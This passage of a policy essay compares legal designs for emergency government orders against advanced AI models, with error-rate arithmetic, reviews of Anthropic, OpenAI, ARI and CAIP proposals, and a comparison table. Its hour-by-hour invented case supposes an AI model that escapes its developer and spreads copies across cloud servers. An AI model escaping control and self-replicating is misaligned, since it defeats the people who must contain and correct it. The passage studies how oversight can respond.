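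Legislatures should not copy the 1 percent figure into law, though. A certifier who signed whenever the chance of an emergency was just above 1 percent would issue about 90 orders for each real emergency, and companies and the public would probably stop taking the orders seriously after a few false alarms.

One combined design lets either of two certifiers start an order but requires both to continue it. If each certifier is 80 percent accurate, 96 of every 100 real emergencies get an order at once. If the certifiers learn nothing new and vote the same way again, only 64 of those orders continue. That leaves 36 of the 100 emergencies without an order, the same number as under a strict two-key rule, although 32 of them had one for a few days.

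The result is much better if the evidence improves between the votes. Suppose each certifier is right 95 percent of the time at the second vote and judges the case afresh. About 87 of the 100 real emergencies then keep their order. Of every 100 cases without an emergency, 36 still begin with a false alarm, but fewer than one of those orders survives the second vote. A deadline that only gives the second certifier time to read the same file gains little, so the statute should require someone to order tests and copy records as soon as the first certifier signs.

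Ackerman's rising majorities and the confirmation deadlines in Britain and France apply the same idea to whole legislatures. In any version, the official must not be able to sign an identical order the day after the first one lapses. The ARTICLE ONE Act bars this for presidential declarations, and an AI statute would need to allow a new order only on new evidence.

### Amodei's proposal and others

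Days before the June 2026 order, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company it would hit, called for a joint design in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared advanced AI models to airplanes and argued that the government should have the power to "block or deter" their deployment. He would require a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects, to test models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. The government could act only on those four risks and in light of the third party's assessment, with protections against political favoritism.

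Amodei published the essay on 10 June, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived two days later. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites this sequence as evidence that the country needs a more stable system than improvised orders. Rozenshtein writes that Amodei presumably did not have in mind a letter without standards, based on contested facts.

Anthropic's more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published at the same time, offers legislators a menu of options. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. One violation is a finding, by the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluator, that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards. The others are procedural, such as a missing report or an evaluator who had too little time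 or access. These procedural grounds are well chosen because a lab could not escape the rule by keeping evaluators out.

Under another option, the agency would have to sue to get a remedy. If an evaluator, the agency and a judge all had to agree, and each was independently right 80 percent of the time, false alarms would fall below 1 percent but the government would miss about 49 percent of real emergencies. To address this, Anthropic's framework would let the agency impose a provisional remedy when a catastrophe is imminent. The remedy would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it.

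These limits would have protected Anthropic in June. The evaluator must have no financial interest in the developer, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so Amazon's report could not have supplied the required finding. A neutral evaluator might have reached the same conclusion, but the Commerce Secretary would have had to wait for it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposed duties would fall only on very large developers, including Anthropic, which answers part of that charge. But a company about to face regulation may still not propose the best limits on its regulator.

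OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Anthropic's, gave the evaluator much less influence. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

In November, Amodei widened his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He now wanted the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, subject to a "well-defined administrative process" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This matters if a model escapes before any customer has used it, because the June framework's remedies mainly restrict deployment.

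The clearest provisional design is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A senior official in an office named by statute, informed by technical advisers, could halt a model's development, internal use or release at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would then rule quickly, and the order would stay in force until it ruled or a fixed period ended. Government examiners would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm that existing standards did not cover, and their report could support an order.

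ARI's design lets one person act quickly and requires the government to justify continuing. Its weak point may be the standard of proof. The court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". A judge could read that as requiring that severe harm be likely, and an official who acted on a 15 percent chance would then lose, even though the stakes might justify acting at 10 percent. Congress could avoid this by requiring substantial evidence of a serious *risk* and stating how large the risk must be.

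ARI also proposes that disagreements about safeguards should, by default, halt further development or deployment until they are resolved. This is in effect an "either" rule, since one doubter is enough to stop the work. It would work better for a model still inside a lab, where delay does the public little harm, than for a service that hospitals already use.

The Center for AI Policy's model bill would compensate innocent parties harmed when the government intervenes in an AI emergency. Paying a hospital for a mistaken shutdown would not undo the harm to patients, but it would make the government bear part of the cost of its false alarm.

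### The invented case, hour by hour

Suppose Congress has combined these ideas. The Commerce Secretary or the chair of an on-call expert panel can sign a 72-hour order. To extend it, both must sign and the government must ask a judge for an extension. The Secretary trusts the experts who put the chance of uncontrollable spread at 5 percent, while the chair trusts those who put it at 40 percent.

If the lab calls at 8 p.m. on Friday, the Secretary or the chair can sign an order by 9:30. The order would take the original copy of the escaped model offline and tell the companies hosting the other copies to isolate those servers and preserve their logs, while leaving services for hospitals and banks running. The statute would have to bind the hosting companies explicitly, which the FRONTIER Act may not do. A 5 percent chance that the threat is real is enough to justify such a narrow order, because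 it does little harm if it proves mistaken. The Secretary and the chair can therefore agree to act on Friday night without first settling which experts are right.

If the law had instead required both signatures for a full shutdown from the start, with a threshold of 10 percent, the Secretary would have refused to sign, and the copies would have kept spreading overnight.

Around midday on Saturday, the testers finish running the lab's original model against a simulated network. Suppose the test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. If the model breaks in, the odds of uncontrollable spread quadruple. The Secretary's estimate rises from 5 percent to about 17 percent and the chair's from 40 percent to about 73 percent, so both have grounds to continue. If the model fails, the Secretary's estimate drops to about 1 percent and the chair's to about 14 percent, so they still disagree.

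The cloud companies' logs might arrive on Sunday. If they were also reassuring, and as reliable as the test, the chair's estimate would fall to 4 percent, and the two certifiers could let the order lapse. If the logs were alarming, they would cancel out the test result and return the estimates to 5 and 40 percent. The order would then expire at 9:30 p.m. on Monday with the dispute unresolved, which is the main risk of requiring both certifiers to agree to continue it. The law could reduce this risk by allowing a single extension of a few days when the certifiers disagree and a specific test is still running.

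If both sign by Monday night, the order stays in force while a judge reviews the record, and a ruling could come by the following Friday, two weeks before the election. A president who wanted the matter dropped could probably dismiss the chair lawfully on Saturday. Friday's order would stand, but it would end on Monday unless a successor added the second signature.

The timing also depends on how soon the lab reports the incident. Anthropic's June framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which is far too long for this case. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under that rule, a slower lab could have waited until Saturday evening to report. By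 then, the fast design would already have issued its order and received its first test result.

The table compares the designs, assuming that each certifier is right 80 percent of the time at a first vote and 95 percent at a second, when the evidence is better. The "one official" could be a president, a department head or the director of a testing institute.

| Design | False alarms per 100 cases without an emergency | Missed emergencies per 100 real ones | First order in the invented case |
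|---|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 20 | 20 | Friday night, if that official is willing |
| Majority of five experts decides | 6 (about 15 with shared bad evidence) | 6 (about 15 with shared bad evidence) | Saturday, after the panel has studied the evidence |
| Official needs an expert finding, a second key or a legislative vote first | 4 | 36 | Saturday at the earliest; days later if Congress must vote |
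| Either of two certifiers can act alone | 36 | 4 | Friday night |
| One official starts; a second body confirms on better evidence | 20 start, 1 lasts | 20 never get an order, 4 more lose it | Friday night, if that official is willing |
| Either starts; both must continue on the same evidence | 36 start, 4 last | 4 never get an order, 32 more lose it | Friday night |
| Either starts; both must continue on better evidence | 36 start, fewer than 1 lasts | 4 never get an order, 9 more lose it | Friday night |
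| No emergency power | 0 | 100, where ordinary law falls short | None; officials rely on warrants and requests |

The last combined design, with better evidence at the second vote, does well on both errors after that vote but produces many short false alarms before it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends almost entirely on keeping the first order narrow. If the first order could shut down every service the lab sells, 36 brief outages per 100 groundless reports would be intolerable, and the threshold for signing would return to about 10 percent.

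The arithmetic also holds only if certifiers are honest. A certifier who raises a false alarm for political reasons does not need it to last. A 72-hour order signed on the Saturday before a Tuesday election would expire on election day, after it had served its political purpose and before any judge had to rule. Congress could limit this by letting one certifier acting alone isolate only a model that had left its developer's control, and by requiring both signatures from the outset for any order that interrupts a service already open to the public.
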